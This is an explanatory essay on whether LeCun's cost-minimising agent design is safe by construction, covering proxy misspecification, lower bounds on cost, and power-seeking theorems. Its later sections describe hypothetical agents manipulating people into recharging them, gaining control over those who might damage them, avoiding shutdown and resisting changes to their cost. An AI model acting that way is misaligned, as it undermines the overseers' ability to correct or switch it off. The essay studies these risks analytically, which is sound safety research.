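# Choosing the Lowest-Cost Action: Why Cost Minimisation Does Not by Itself Make an Agent Safe

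## Choosing the lowest-cost action, and the claim that this is safe

A machine that minimises cost predicts what each available action would lead to and scores how bad each predicted outcome would be. This score is the cost, and the machine takes the action with the lowest one. A satnav does this when it picks the route with the shortest predicted travel time, and control engineers have used the same method to run machinery for decades. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed that general-purpose AI systems should work this way too. He has since argued that such systems can be safe by design, because people write the costs and so decide what the machine will do.

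Much of that argument is right. Whether it is enough depends on how well the number the machine minimises matches what its designers care about, and it helps to have separate terms for the two.

### The rule

Suppose a robot has to carry a blood sample across a hospital to the laboratory. Its *action space* is the set of actions, or whole plans, that its search can reach. This set may be larger than its designers had in mind, since designers tend to give a robot a few basic movements and let software combine them. Five possible moves at each of twenty steps already make about 95 trillion plans that nobody has looked through.

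An agent, here, is any machine that picks its own actions. Its *world model* is the part that predicts what an action will lead to. The *stated cost*, C(a), is the number the agent computes for action a from that prediction and tries to make small. The *true cost*, T(a), is the number the designers would give action a if they knew its results and had left nothing out. We use T(a) to judge the agent's choice, although no machine computes it and the designers may never write it down.

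With A for the action space, the *lowest-cost rule* takes one line:

`chosen action = argmin C(a), over all a in A`

"Argmin" means the action at which C is smallest, not the smallest value of C. T does not appear in the line, so the rule serves the designers only to the extent that the action with the lowest C also does well on T.

Calling the quantity a "cost" makes little difference, because the action with the lowest cost, C(a), is also the action with the highest score, −C(a). LeCun describes cost as a negative reward, where reward is the quantity that a machine maximises in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a forum post that summarises his design, calls the two mathematically equivalent.

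### A robot with four routes

Suppose the designers want the sample to arrive quickly, so they define the stated cost as the number of minutes taken. In the invented figures below, one point of harm counts as much as one minute, so the true cost is minutes plus harm.

| Action | Stated cost (minutes) | Harm | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the corridor to clear | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Take the long way round | 5 | 0 | 5 |
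| Weave between people | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Cross an empty sterile room (never listed by the designers) | 2 | 50 | 52 |

The designers thought of three actions: waiting, going round and weaving. The rule picks weaving, which takes 4 minutes but has the highest true cost of the three. Going round would have taken one minute more and bothered nobody.

The software has not malfunctioned. The world model got the minutes right, the search found the real minimum, and the robot did what its cost function told it to do. The trouble lies entirely in the harm column, which the robot never computes. (The sterile room, if the search can reach it, makes things a great deal worse.)

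### LeCun's architecture

A one-number cost is a toy example. LeCun's 2022 position paper proposes a design with the same parts in a much richer form. He expects that working out the details will probably take many years.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, a company summary of the proposal, describes six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world from sensor data. The world model predicts later states, given an imagined sequence of actions. The cost module turns any state, real or predicted, into a single number, which LeCun calls energy and describes as a level of "discomfort". The actor proposes sequences of actions and searches for a good one. A short-term memory stores states with their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task.

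Suppose the hospital robot is at the ward door and the corridor is full. Perception produces this starting state, and the actor proposes a sequence of movements. The world model predicts the state after the first movement, uses that prediction to predict the state after the second, and continues to the end of the plan. The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores. The actor then changes the sequence to lower the total, and the loop repeats until it has settled on a low-cost plan. The robot carries out only the first movement, or the first few, before observing its surroundings again and making a new plan.

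Engineers call this model-predictive control. LeCun acknowledges borrowing it, and he traces the use of such forward predictions in control theory to the 1950s. People supply the model and the cost in the classical version, whereas LeCun's machine learns its world model, and part of its cost, from data.

The modules are also differentiable, so the software can calculate how a small change in any action would change the total cost. It can then adjust a whole plan to lower its cost instead of trying plans one at a time. Where the cost changes too abruptly for this, LeCun allows other search methods, such as tree search. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), a set of notes on the design, contrasts this with reinforcement learning. Because the cost function is known, the agent need not act in the real world to find out what an action would cost. This is itself a safety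 advantage. A robot of this kind can work out that knocking over a patient has a high cost without doing it, provided that its world model predicts the fall and its cost function counts it.

LeCun writes the cost of a state s as the sum of two parts, C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s). IC is the *intrinsic cost*, a hard-wired sum of basic drives. For a robot these might include electrical danger, a low battery or excessive force on a limb, and LeCun would also add social terms, such as finding human pain unpleasant. TC is the *critic*, a trained network that predicts future intrinsic cost, so the agent doesn't have to simulate the far future in detail. To train the critic, the agent retrieves a past state from memory, along with the intrinsic cost that followed some time later, and adjusts the critic to predict that cost from the state. Both parts are weighted sums of smaller terms, and the configurator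 sets the weights, so the same agent can pursue different subgoals at different times.

LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable under both learning and outside modification, so that the agent's behaviour cannot drift. He is more cautious about the weights than about most of the design. He writes that too much freedom to adjust the intrinsic terms, which include safety guardrails, could make the basic drives hard to control.

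Because planning is slow, the agent can also train a separate network, the policy module, to imitate the plans that the search produces. Once trained, this module maps the perceived state directly to an action, without using the world model or the cost. LeCun compares using the policy module to fast thinking in people, and planning to slow thinking.

### Guardrails, and the plan as it stands in 2026

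LeCun gives safety more prominence in his lectures than in the paper. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard, he separates a task objective, which measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal, from guardrail objectives, which he defines as immutable terms that ensure safety. The task cost applies to the end of the plan. The guardrail costs apply to every state along the way, so a collision on the way to the laboratory would add to the plan's total cost.

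He applies the same idea to plans made at several levels of detail. His example is a trip from New York University to Paris. The top level plans to get to the airport and catch a plane. Each of those steps becomes a task for the level below, down to walking out of the office and hailing a taxi. Every level has guardrails. Since nobody can predict a taxi ride exactly, the agent may consider several possible outcomes for a plan and choose by the average cost or the worst case.

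In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University on 1 April 2026, LeCun (2026) keeps this scheme. He now defines a world model as a causal model that predicts the outcome of an intervention on a system, given an observation of that system. The model makes this prediction in an abstract representation that leaves out much of the detail. This makes long-range planning feasible, but a cost term can then depend only on what the representation keeps. He reports robots that plan with learned world models, but still presents the complete architecture as a long-term vision.

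AMI Labs, the company he co-founded to build such systems, says they will be "controllable and safe" and will plan actions "subject to safety guardrails". Its intended uses include robotics, healthcare and industrial process control, which would cover the hospital robot.

### The claim

LeCun's case for safety begins with a criticism of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, which produce text one piece at a time. In the Harvard lecture he supposes that each piece has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, so an answer of n pieces is correct with probability (1 − e) to the power n. If e is 1 per cent and the answer has 500 pieces, that probability is less than 1 per cent. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one, and neither is safe to assume. But it explains why he wants systems that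 are controllable "by design, not by fine-tuning" (further training to discourage bad outputs). Planners with guardrails have to satisfy their objectives each time they plan, and he concludes that guardrails "can make them safe by construction".

LeCun's most quoted version of the argument is much shorter. The LessWrong post *Yann LeCun: We only design machines that minimize costs* reproduces it as a tweet, without a date. In the tweet, "doomers" worry that a machine designed to maximise utility will inevitably diverge. Engineers tell them to calm down, saying that they only design machines that minimise costs, that cost functions have a lower bound at zero, and that minimising them cannot cause divergence "unless you're really stupid".

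In 2019 LeCun had given a fuller argument than the joke, in a public exchange with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others about instrumental convergence, the thesis that machines with very different goals would all benefit from protecting themselves and gathering resources. According to *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun replied that the thesis would matter only if people clever enough to build a superintelligent machine were foolish enough to give it "moronic objectives with no safeguards". In the reprint on the website Parlons Futur, he adds that designers would put safeguard terms in the objective, and that competent ones would keep a way of adding new terms when the machine behaved badly in a way they hadn't foreseen.

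Put together from the paper, the lectures and these exchanges, the strongest form of the claim runs:

1. The cost fixes the behaviour. Given its predictions, the agent takes the plan with the lowest cost, and it has no other source of motives.
2. People write the cost.
3. The cost has a floor, so the agent cannot go on for ever driving it lower.
4. People can include safety terms in the cost, protect them from tampering, and add new ones as they learn.

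Therefore people can build such an agent so that it does what they want without doing serious harm.

Each of these points has some merit. It is close to true that the cost fixes the behaviour in the planning mode, and this answers one popular fear. A planner will not try to dominate anyone unless doing so lowers its cost, and LeCun calls the robot takeover story a projection of human nature onto machines. A planner may also be easier to check. *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* suggests that people could inspect the predicted states for catastrophes before the machine acts, if they can decode the world model's representations. But in planning the cost is computed only from predictions, so a false prediction can give a harmful plan a low cost. And when the policy module acts, the cost plays no part in choosing the action. The cost module still scores the current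 state, but only to store the score in memory. The guardrails then protect people only to the extent that the policy module has learned to imitate plans that respected those guardrails.

People write the intrinsic cost directly, but they only train the critic. LeCun lists learning cost modules among the problems still to solve, along with planning with inaccurate world models. The bigger difficulty is writing the right intrinsic cost. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to the position paper, argues that nobody yet knows how to write one that gives strong reason to expect a controllable or benevolent agent that is also capable of, say, human-level scientific research.

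LeCun would answer that engineers will find suitable objectives by trial and error in sandboxed systems, and that humanity has long practice in designing objectives for powerful entities through law-making. The comparison is a good one, but it also counts against his argument, since legislators often learn of a loophole only after someone has used it. An intelligent person can also specify a bad cost, because even a sensible instruction to a robot, such as "Get the sample there quickly", can be one.

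The safety terms are the most promising part of the argument, and the least worked out. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* observes that the position paper does not specify the guardrail terms. The 2019 reply, in which people can always add a term, is also in tension with the 2022 paper, in which nobody may modify the intrinsic cost from outside. Perhaps LeCun means that the agent cannot change its guardrails but its makers can revise them between versions. That would be reasonable, but safety would then depend on the makers noticing a problem before it does much damage. For the hospital robot, the obvious repair is to add a cost term for passing close to people, and how well such repairs work depends on how people build them.

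The tweet's remaining argument, on which it depends almost entirely, is that the cost has a lower bound. LeCun's position paper doesn't require one, since it allows pleasure to register as negative energy. The hospital robot's cost does have a lower bound, because no delivery can take less than zero minutes, but the robot still weaves between people.

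## What a lower bound on the cost guarantees

LeCun's tweet is nearly right if "diverge" has its technical meaning, which is that some number in a calculation grows without limit. If a cost has no lower bound, there may be no lowest-cost action, since for every plan there could be another that scores lower. A lower bound of zero stops the cost from falling without limit.

The people LeCun was answering worry about a different kind of divergence, in which a machine does something its designers did not intend. The hospital robot does this at a finite stated cost of 4 minutes.

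A lower bound on the cost does not guarantee that a lowest-cost action exists. Suppose a machine's cost is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of backup copies it makes of a file. The cost never drops below zero, but each further copy lowers it, so no action has the lowest cost. The bound also doesn't limit the number of copies.

### Writing a maximiser as a minimiser

If a utility U (a score that an agent tries to maximise) can never exceed some number M, then the cost C = M − U is never negative, and the action with the highest U has the lowest C. This also holds when the agent is unsure what its actions will lead to and chooses by averages, because the average of C is M minus the average of U, so the ranking of gambles stays the same.

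The philosopher Nick Bostrom's stock example of a dangerous machine is one whose only goal is to make paperclips. It can reach only a finite amount of matter, so it can make at most some number M of them. If we define its cost as M minus the number of paperclips it has made, the cost has a lower bound of zero, which the machine reaches when it has turned everything it can into paperclips.

A utility with no upper limit needs a different formula. One choice is C = exp(−U), which is always positive and falls as U rises. It ranks certain outcomes exactly as U does, but it can rank gambles differently. Suppose action A gives a utility of 1 for certain, while B gives 0 or 3 with equal chances. B has the higher average utility, 1.5, so a utility maximiser chooses it. But A has a cost of exp(−1), about 0.37, while B has a cost of 1 or about 0.05, an average of about 0.52, so a cost minimiser chooses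 A. This lower bound changes behaviour by making the minimiser less willing to gamble, but both machines still seek higher U.

A lower bound on the stated cost C also puts no limit on the true cost T. If the harm of crossing the sterile room were 50 million points instead of 50, the robot would still compute a cost of 2 minutes. To get a limit on T from a limit on C, designers would need to know how the two are related, for instance that T(a) is at most C(a) + k for every action a in the action space. Then the true cost of the chosen action would be at most k above the lowest stated cost. For the hospital robot, the sterile room alone would require k to be at least 50, and the designers didn't know that the sterile room was an option.

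### A cost that is either 0 or 1

Perhaps the problem is that an agent can always reduce a cost measured in minutes a little further. An all-or-nothing cost looks safer, because the agent has nothing left to gain once the job is done.

The AI-risk writer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Edge instantiation*, tries this on a machine that has to fill a cauldron. Put in terms of cost, the machine scores 0 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 1 if it doesn't. The machine can't be sure that any plan will work, so it compares expected costs:

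`expected cost = 1 × P(failure) + 0 × P(success) = P(failure)`

Suppose that adding four buckets and stopping works 99.9 per cent of the time, which gives an expected cost of 0.001. The machine could also build copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron, in case one of them breaks or something removes the water. If this raises the chance of success to 99.99 per cent, the expected cost falls to 0.0001, so a machine that minimises expected cost will build the copies. Although a single outcome can have a cost of zero, a plan's expected cost stays above zero as long as the agent assigns any probability to failure.

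How far this applies to LeCun's design depends on how the planner handles uncertainty. If the world model predicts one outcome for each plan, the four buckets score exactly zero and no plan can score lower. If the planner averages over several possible outcomes, which LeCun allows, the rule behaves as Yudkowsky describes. If it uses the worst case instead, every plan that might fail scores 1, and only a plan that rules out failure scores lower. So the problem comes from accounting for uncertainty, which designers would normally consider an improvement.

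The elaborate plan also has to lower the risk of failure by the machine's own estimate, and for most machines today it wouldn't. For example, a crowd of robots carrying water could easily knock over the cauldron. The worry is about agents competent enough for extra precautions to work.

### Convexity and trade-offs

One reply to LeCun's tweet accepts that minimising and maximising are the same thing, and says the real distinction is between convex and non-convex problems. A cost is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Any point that is lowest among its neighbours is then lowest overall. Engineers like convex problems because a search that keeps moving to lower costs won't get stuck at a point that is only lowest locally. Costs computed through a large learned world model generally aren't convex, so the reply is right that familiar engineering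 guarantees don't carry over.

But convexity only helps the search find the lowest stated cost. Suppose a robot chooses a speed v between 0 and 2 metres per second. Its stated cost is (2 − v)², and its true cost is (2 − v)² + 3v², because speed frightens patients. Both are convex. The stated cost is lowest at 2 metres per second, where the true cost is 12. The true cost is lowest at 0.5 metres per second, where it is 3. Because the stated cost is convex, the robot chooses 2 metres per second every time. With a non-convex stated cost, a weak search might have stopped at a slower speed by luck.

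The second point in the same reply seems more important. Real tasks involve trade-offs and limited resources, so an agent will often be unable to bring its cost down to zero. The floor then has no effect on what it does. Adding 100 to every cost would raise the floor without changing any choice, because the rule depends only on differences between plans. The choice does depend on anything that would loosen the limits, such as more energy, more time or fewer people in the way.

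### Why control lowers so many costs

This is the idea behind instrumental convergence, the thesis that LeCun and Russell debated in 2019. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such means, since these would help with a wide range of goals.

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, applies the idea to LeCun's intrinsic cost in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. LeCun's paper suggests cost terms that work like hunger, pain and curiosity. If a low battery adds to the cost and people might decline to recharge the machine, it can lower its expected cost by charming them into recharging it, or by reaching a place where it can recharge without permission. If damage adds to the cost and people might cause it, the machine can lower its expected cost by gaining control over those people. A machine with a cost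 for boredom has a similar reason to secure its own supply of novelty.

Byrnes has two objections to deleting those three terms: the machine may not learn properly without curiosity, and useful goals such as designing a better solar cell raise the same problem. Another proposal is to treat the machines well, since people also feel hunger and pain and still make good colleagues. Byrnes points out that people also have built-in motives to be kind and follow norms. Treating a sociopath well doesn't make him kind, because he feels hunger and pain but lacks the motive for kindness.

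Hunger in this sense has a lower bound, reached when the battery is full. But LeCun's agent minimises cost over the long run, and somebody could always unplug the charger later. A robot has no reason to secure next year's electricity if it plans only ten minutes ahead or if its cost ends with the delivery. LeCun's critic is meant to make the agent look further ahead than that.

The argument also needs the benefits of control to outweigh the drawbacks of getting it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people with their aims, but most people sensibly don't try to become one. If a machine's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, it would be irrational for it to stop on the way and hoard resources, because that would delay the milk. A planner compares whole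 plans, including the time and risk of getting control. Byrnes identifies a consideration that favours control, but how often it outweighs the others depends on everything else in the cost.

### The power-seeking theorems

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove a general result about how often seeking power is optimal. They work with Markov decision processes, which have a finite set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the largest total reward, with rewards shrinking by a factor γ for each step of delay. Subtracting each reward from the largest one gives a cost that is never below zero, and the optimal policies stay the same.

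They define the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

`POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]`

V* is the total reward that the best policy collects starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent can't control its starting state. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can stay put, or move to one other state and stay there, has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

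These averages depend on how the reward functions are sampled, so the main theorems are instead about the number of ways to rearrange a reward function's rewards among the states. If one branch of the environment contains a copy of everything the other branch offers, then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger branch as favour the smaller.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, where the player can be eaten by a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. Converted to costs, their numbers are 0, 5 and 10, which can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. The lowest-cost outcome is being eaten in two of the six and eating a fruit in the other four. Most of these assignments therefore favour staying alive, although none is defined in terms of survival,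 and all of them have a lower bound.

Designers often represent shutdown as a state with no exit. Turner and colleagues conclude that in many environments with such a state, policies that maximise long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal policies for far-sighted agents tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. They say they don't yet formally understand when such policies would disempower others.

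Real machines aren't optimal, and Turner has since come to regard optimal policies as a misleading way to think about AI safety. His paper with Tadepalli replaces optimality with a much weaker property, *retargetability*. A decision-making procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if shuffling its settings can turn any choice of A into a choice of B. If n different shuffles always do this, and their results don't overlap, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. At the start of the game Montezuma's Revenge, if A is "down" and B is the four other moves, n is 4 for an agent that picks the move with the highest immediate reward. Even choosing a move at random is retargetable, though always going down regardless of the settings is not.

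Turner and Tadepalli add that a network trained with a reward function may not end up pursuing that reward. This caveat matters less for LeCun's planner because it searches directly for the lowest-cost plan.

### What the theorems leave open

Counting shuffles is not enough to predict what a particular machine will do, because nobody designs a cost by shuffling one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they think it may be hard to find one that avoids the problem.

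Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues the point much more forcefully. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her. If blackmail and murder were added to the list, most ways of shuffling the values would make a crime his top choice. But nothing in his upbringing was likely to shuffle his values, so this doesn't show that he was lucky to turn out decent. Thorstad thinks a machine with a reasonable capacity for moral learning and reasonable training data would be in much the same position.

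He also offers a reductio, which replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave, where it might count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so designers could make a machine safe by telling it about Dreamland. If instead a sensible machine would treat all the sheep-counting as one dull outcome, then the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, and the original result about shutdown is much less convincing too. This seems a sound objection to using the number of states to predict behaviour, but it doesn't affect Byrnes's argument, which starts from particular cost terms that LeCun proposed.

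How much power an agent would seek is a further question. Thorstad points out that he wants money but wouldn't rob a bank to get it, and argues that the case for catastrophe needs agents that would accept humanity being disempowered to achieve their goals. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they place at least some value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

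In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. He drops the assumptions about rewards at each step and considers any agent that maximises expected utility over a finite set of final outcomes. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, he draws the utilities at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. He concludes that the claim may have limited predictive value, because it is often impossible to say which of two options gives more power without knowing the agent's goals. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

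Utilities over a finite set of outcomes always have a maximum, and Tarsney scales them to lie between 0 and 1. Every agent he considers therefore also minimises a cost, 1 − U, which cannot fall below zero. If power-seeking is a problem for these agents, the lower bound on cost has not removed it.

Gallow also draws desires at random and gets a more mixed result. In a single choice between two options, neither is more likely to be rational. With more options and some further assumptions, there is a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, roughly as happens with the cauldron. Over a series of choices, there are biases towards keeping more choices available later and preserving one's desires, but none towards survival or resources as such.

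LeCun's fallback is that designers can add new cost terms when a machine misbehaves, but the bias towards preserving desires could lead the machine to resist this. A planner scores predicted futures with its present cost. If it foresees that people will try to change that cost, and that it would then act differently, the future in which they succeed will often score worse than the one in which they fail. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. They may be right about rationality, but a planner acts on the score it computes, so designers would have to make sure that this score gives it no reason to resist the change.

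The sceptics are right that the theorems don't give a probability that a carefully designed machine will seek power. But much of their reassurance comes from expecting machines to learn what people care about. Thorstad grants that goals could go badly wrong if people had to formalise them and hard-code them into the machine, which is how LeCun proposes to build the intrinsic cost.

### What a floor does buy

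One advantage of a floor on cost is that it rules out unlimited prizes. For an agent whose utility has no ceiling, a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion units is worth 1,000 units on average, so it beats a certain 100. Such an agent might abandon any sensible plan for a tiny chance of a large enough prize. But if the hospital robot has a safe route that takes 5 minutes, a gamble with a one-in-a-billion chance of improving on it can save at most five billionths of a minute on average, so almost any delay from trying it would outweigh the benefit.

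This protection does not extend to very high costs. If the cost has no upper bound, a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion-point cost adds 1,000 points to the average, and the agent may go to extraordinary lengths to avoid that risk. Designers can also cap the cost, but then the agent will treat every disaster beyond the cap as equally bad.

A floor can also produce ties. When several plans score exactly zero, the rule has no reason to prefer the elaborate one, and designers can tell the agent to choose whichever takes the least effort. As a pure tie-breaker this won't stop the cauldron machine, because 0.001 and 0.0001 aren't tied. It works better to charge for effort from the start. Let E(a) be the effort that plan a takes, and have the agent minimise C(a) + λE(a), where C(a) is now the expected cost and λ is the price of a unit of effort. Because C can't be negative, the effort of the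 chosen plan, a*, has a limit. For any other available plan b:

`E(a*) ≤ E(b) + C(b) / λ`

Suppose the machine measures effort in buckets carried, and each bucket adds 0.001 to the cost. Filling the cauldron normally takes four buckets and has an expected cost of 0.001 apart from effort. The formula then rules out any plan that takes more than 4 + 1 = 5 buckets, however much it reduces the risk of failure. Without a floor there would be no such limit, because a sufficiently negative cost could offset any amount of effort.

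This is probably the best argument for LeCun's lower bound, and it is stronger than the one in the tweet. But the limit applies only to what the designers count as effort. They would have to include the work done by any copies the machine builds. Even then, the limit would not protect the people in the hospital corridor, because weaving between them is hardly more work than going the long way round.

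## Costs that leave out something that matters

The hospital robot weaves between people because its cost includes time but not harm. To isolate the effect of such an omission, suppose that the world model predicts every outcome correctly, the robot computes its cost without error, and the designers have listed every action it can take.

A robot that minimises a cost will not necessarily leave alone the things its cost omits. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) considered a system that optimises a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. He wrote that such a system will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, and that the result may be very bad if people care about one of them. He compared this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

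Indifference to a variable leads to extremes because that variable is connected to others that the cost does include. The robot's cost doesn't include its distance from patients, but a path that passes closer to them is usually shorter. Each centimetre closer saves a little time and carries no penalty, so the lowest-cost path brushes past people's sleeves. If distance had no effect on time, the robot would have no reason to pass so close, which is presumably why Russell wrote "often" rather than "always".

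### Why the agent uses up what the cost omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a version of Russell's point in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the state of the world by a list of features, each a number that measures something people care about. The true utility depends on all the features and goes up whenever any of them goes up. Each feature also has a lower bound, the worst value it can take.

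The agent maximises a *proxy*, a measure that stands in for the true utility, which is what people care about. The proxy increases with each feature it includes, but it includes only some of the features that matter to them. The stated cost is the negative of the proxy, and the true cost is the negative of the true utility.

The model also has a *resource constraint*, which limits the states the agent can reach. More of any feature uses up more of some shared resource, such as money, time or floor space, and the total can't exceed what is available. (Some papers call the function behind this limit a "cost function", but the agent doesn't minimise it.)

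Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the agent settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every omitted feature is at its lower bound. If an omitted feature were still above its lower bound, the agent could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, which doesn't depend on that feature. This would free some of the shared resource, which the agent could use to increase a feature that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the original state didn't maximise it.

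The argument doesn't use true utility, so it holds however much people value the omitted feature. It does rely on the strong assumption that the agent can always turn what it saves on one feature into more of another. This is plausible for a budget but less so for many other things.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content online. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If no feature can fall below zero, the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The agent then ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In their plot of the optimisation, true utility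 rises at first, levels off and then falls, and it ends below its starting level whichever two features the proxy includes.

Still, they point out that driving the omitted features to their lower bounds "may not even be suboptimal". Whether people end up worse off depends on what they get in exchange.

### A worked example

The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, which is forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, gives an example small enough to work through by hand. People care about two features, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. True utility is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and the resource constraint is

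`2^x + 2^y ≤ 20`

so each extra unit of a feature uses twice as much of the resource as the unit before. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is just x.

| State | x | y | Resource used | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First possible start | 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| Second possible start | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Highest proxy | 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |
| Highest true utility | 3.32 | 3.32 | 20 | 6.64 |

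An agent that starts at (3, 3) can at first raise x without touching y, because 4 units of the resource are unused. By the time it has used them, x is about 3.58 and true utility has risen to 6.58, close to the best possible. From there it can raise x only by lowering y. At (4, 2) true utility is back to its starting value of 6. The agent then gives up the last 2 units of y to gain a quarter of a unit of x and finishes with a true utility of 4.25.

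When the same agent starts from (2, 2) with the same proxy, it finishes at the same place, but true utility rises from 4 to 4.25. People who start there are better off for having built the agent, although they could have done much better with a proxy that included y.

### When the loss is certain

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem, about when people are sure to lose, depends on a condition that Neth calls *Compactness*. A set of states is compact if it contains its own edges and doesn't extend to infinity in any direction. The condition is that, ignoring the lower bounds on the features, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and have at least a given level of utility form a compact set, whatever that level is. Roughly, if you change the world far enough in any direction, you get a state that is out of reach or undesirable.

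They prove that when this condition holds, optimising any such incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level, provided that an omitted feature has a low enough lower bound. The proof uses the same swap as before. If the level is 4, for example, compactness guarantees that one of the reachable states with a utility of at least 4 has the highest proxy among them. As long as the omitted feature has room to fall from that state, trading a little of it for a little of an included feature raises the proxy further. The proxy is now higher than in any state with a utility of at least 4, so the agent must end up in a state with a utility below 4.

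In Neth's example, if y could fall to −1 instead of 0, the agent would give up one more unit of y to gain about 0.04 of x. True utility would end at about 3.29, which is lower even than at (2, 2). If y could fall to −10, true utility would end at about −5.7.

Neth argues that Compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee a loss in the actual world, where the lower bounds may not be low. The example satisfies Compactness with y bounded at 0, yet people who start at (2, 2) gain.

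Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes every utility function with a worst possible value. Every state that satisfies the constraint has at least that utility, including states where some feature is arbitrarily low, so the set of states with at least that utility is unbounded. Neth shows that this has little to do with the real problem by using an S-shaped function to compress the utility x + y into the range between 0 and 1. The ranking of states is unchanged and the agent still ends with no y, but Compactness now fails, so the theorem no longer applies.

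He proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every reachable state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its lower bound. By the first theorem, the agent ends up in a state where every omitted feature is at its lower bound, so if Minimal Balance holds, the agent can't have reached the highest true utility.

That only shows that the agent falls short of the ideal, which is a demanding standard. *Actual Balance* compares the result with the present instead. It holds if some omitted feature is above its lower bound today, and every reachable state in which that feature is at its lower bound is worse than today. By the first theorem, the agent then leaves things worse than if it had done nothing. In the example, no state without y has a true utility above 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where true utility is 6, and fails at (2, 2), where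 it is 4.

Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance because the best reachable state is at least as good as today's, so that feature can't be at its lower bound there. Actual Balance also depends only on how people rank states, so squashing the utility function doesn't affect it.

Actual Balance arguably nearly assumes the conclusion, because once we know that the agent will use up everything the proxy omits, the condition amounts to saying that this would be bad. But it is still useful to designers, who can ask whether a particular machine's cost omits something whose complete loss would leave us worse off than now, whatever we got in return. Neth's example is a university department that counts publications and ignores their significance. It may be worth accepting slightly less significant papers to publish more of them, but no number of worthless papers would make up for having no significant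 ones. For the hospital robot, patient safety is an obvious candidate.

Unlike LeCun's lower bound on the stated cost, the lower bounds in this model protect people, because they limit how high the true cost can go.

Neth acknowledges that these results concern the long run and don't show how soon the problem occurs. This is somewhat reassuring if the agent improves its proxy slowly, but less so if the agent is a planner, which searches among complete plans and may choose the one that leads straight to (4.25, 0).

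### Changing the proxy along the way

LeCun replied to worries about bad objectives by saying that designers can add terms later. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a very similar approach, in which a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and either keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the agent off. They find that this works fairly well under the right assumptions.

With no further assumptions, the only safe choice is to switch the agent off immediately, because between two inspections it might destroy an enormous amount of an omitted feature to gain a tiny amount of an included one. The added assumption is that the agent is efficient, meaning it doesn't sacrifice more of the omitted features than its gains require.

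They then define the *sensitivity* of a feature as the extra true utility from using slightly more of the shared resource on it. If the proxy includes the features with the highest sensitivities, a small enough improvement in the proxy also improves true utility. The sensitivities change with the state, so the person has to change the proxy in time. In Neth's example, the person should switch the proxy from x to y when the agent reaches (3.58, 3), where a little of the resource produces one and a half times as much y as x.

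They also show how to reach the best state. At each step, the proxy should include the most and least sensitive features, while the agent keeps all the others constant. This requires some further assumptions about the shapes of the utility function and the constraint, and people must stay able to change the proxy.

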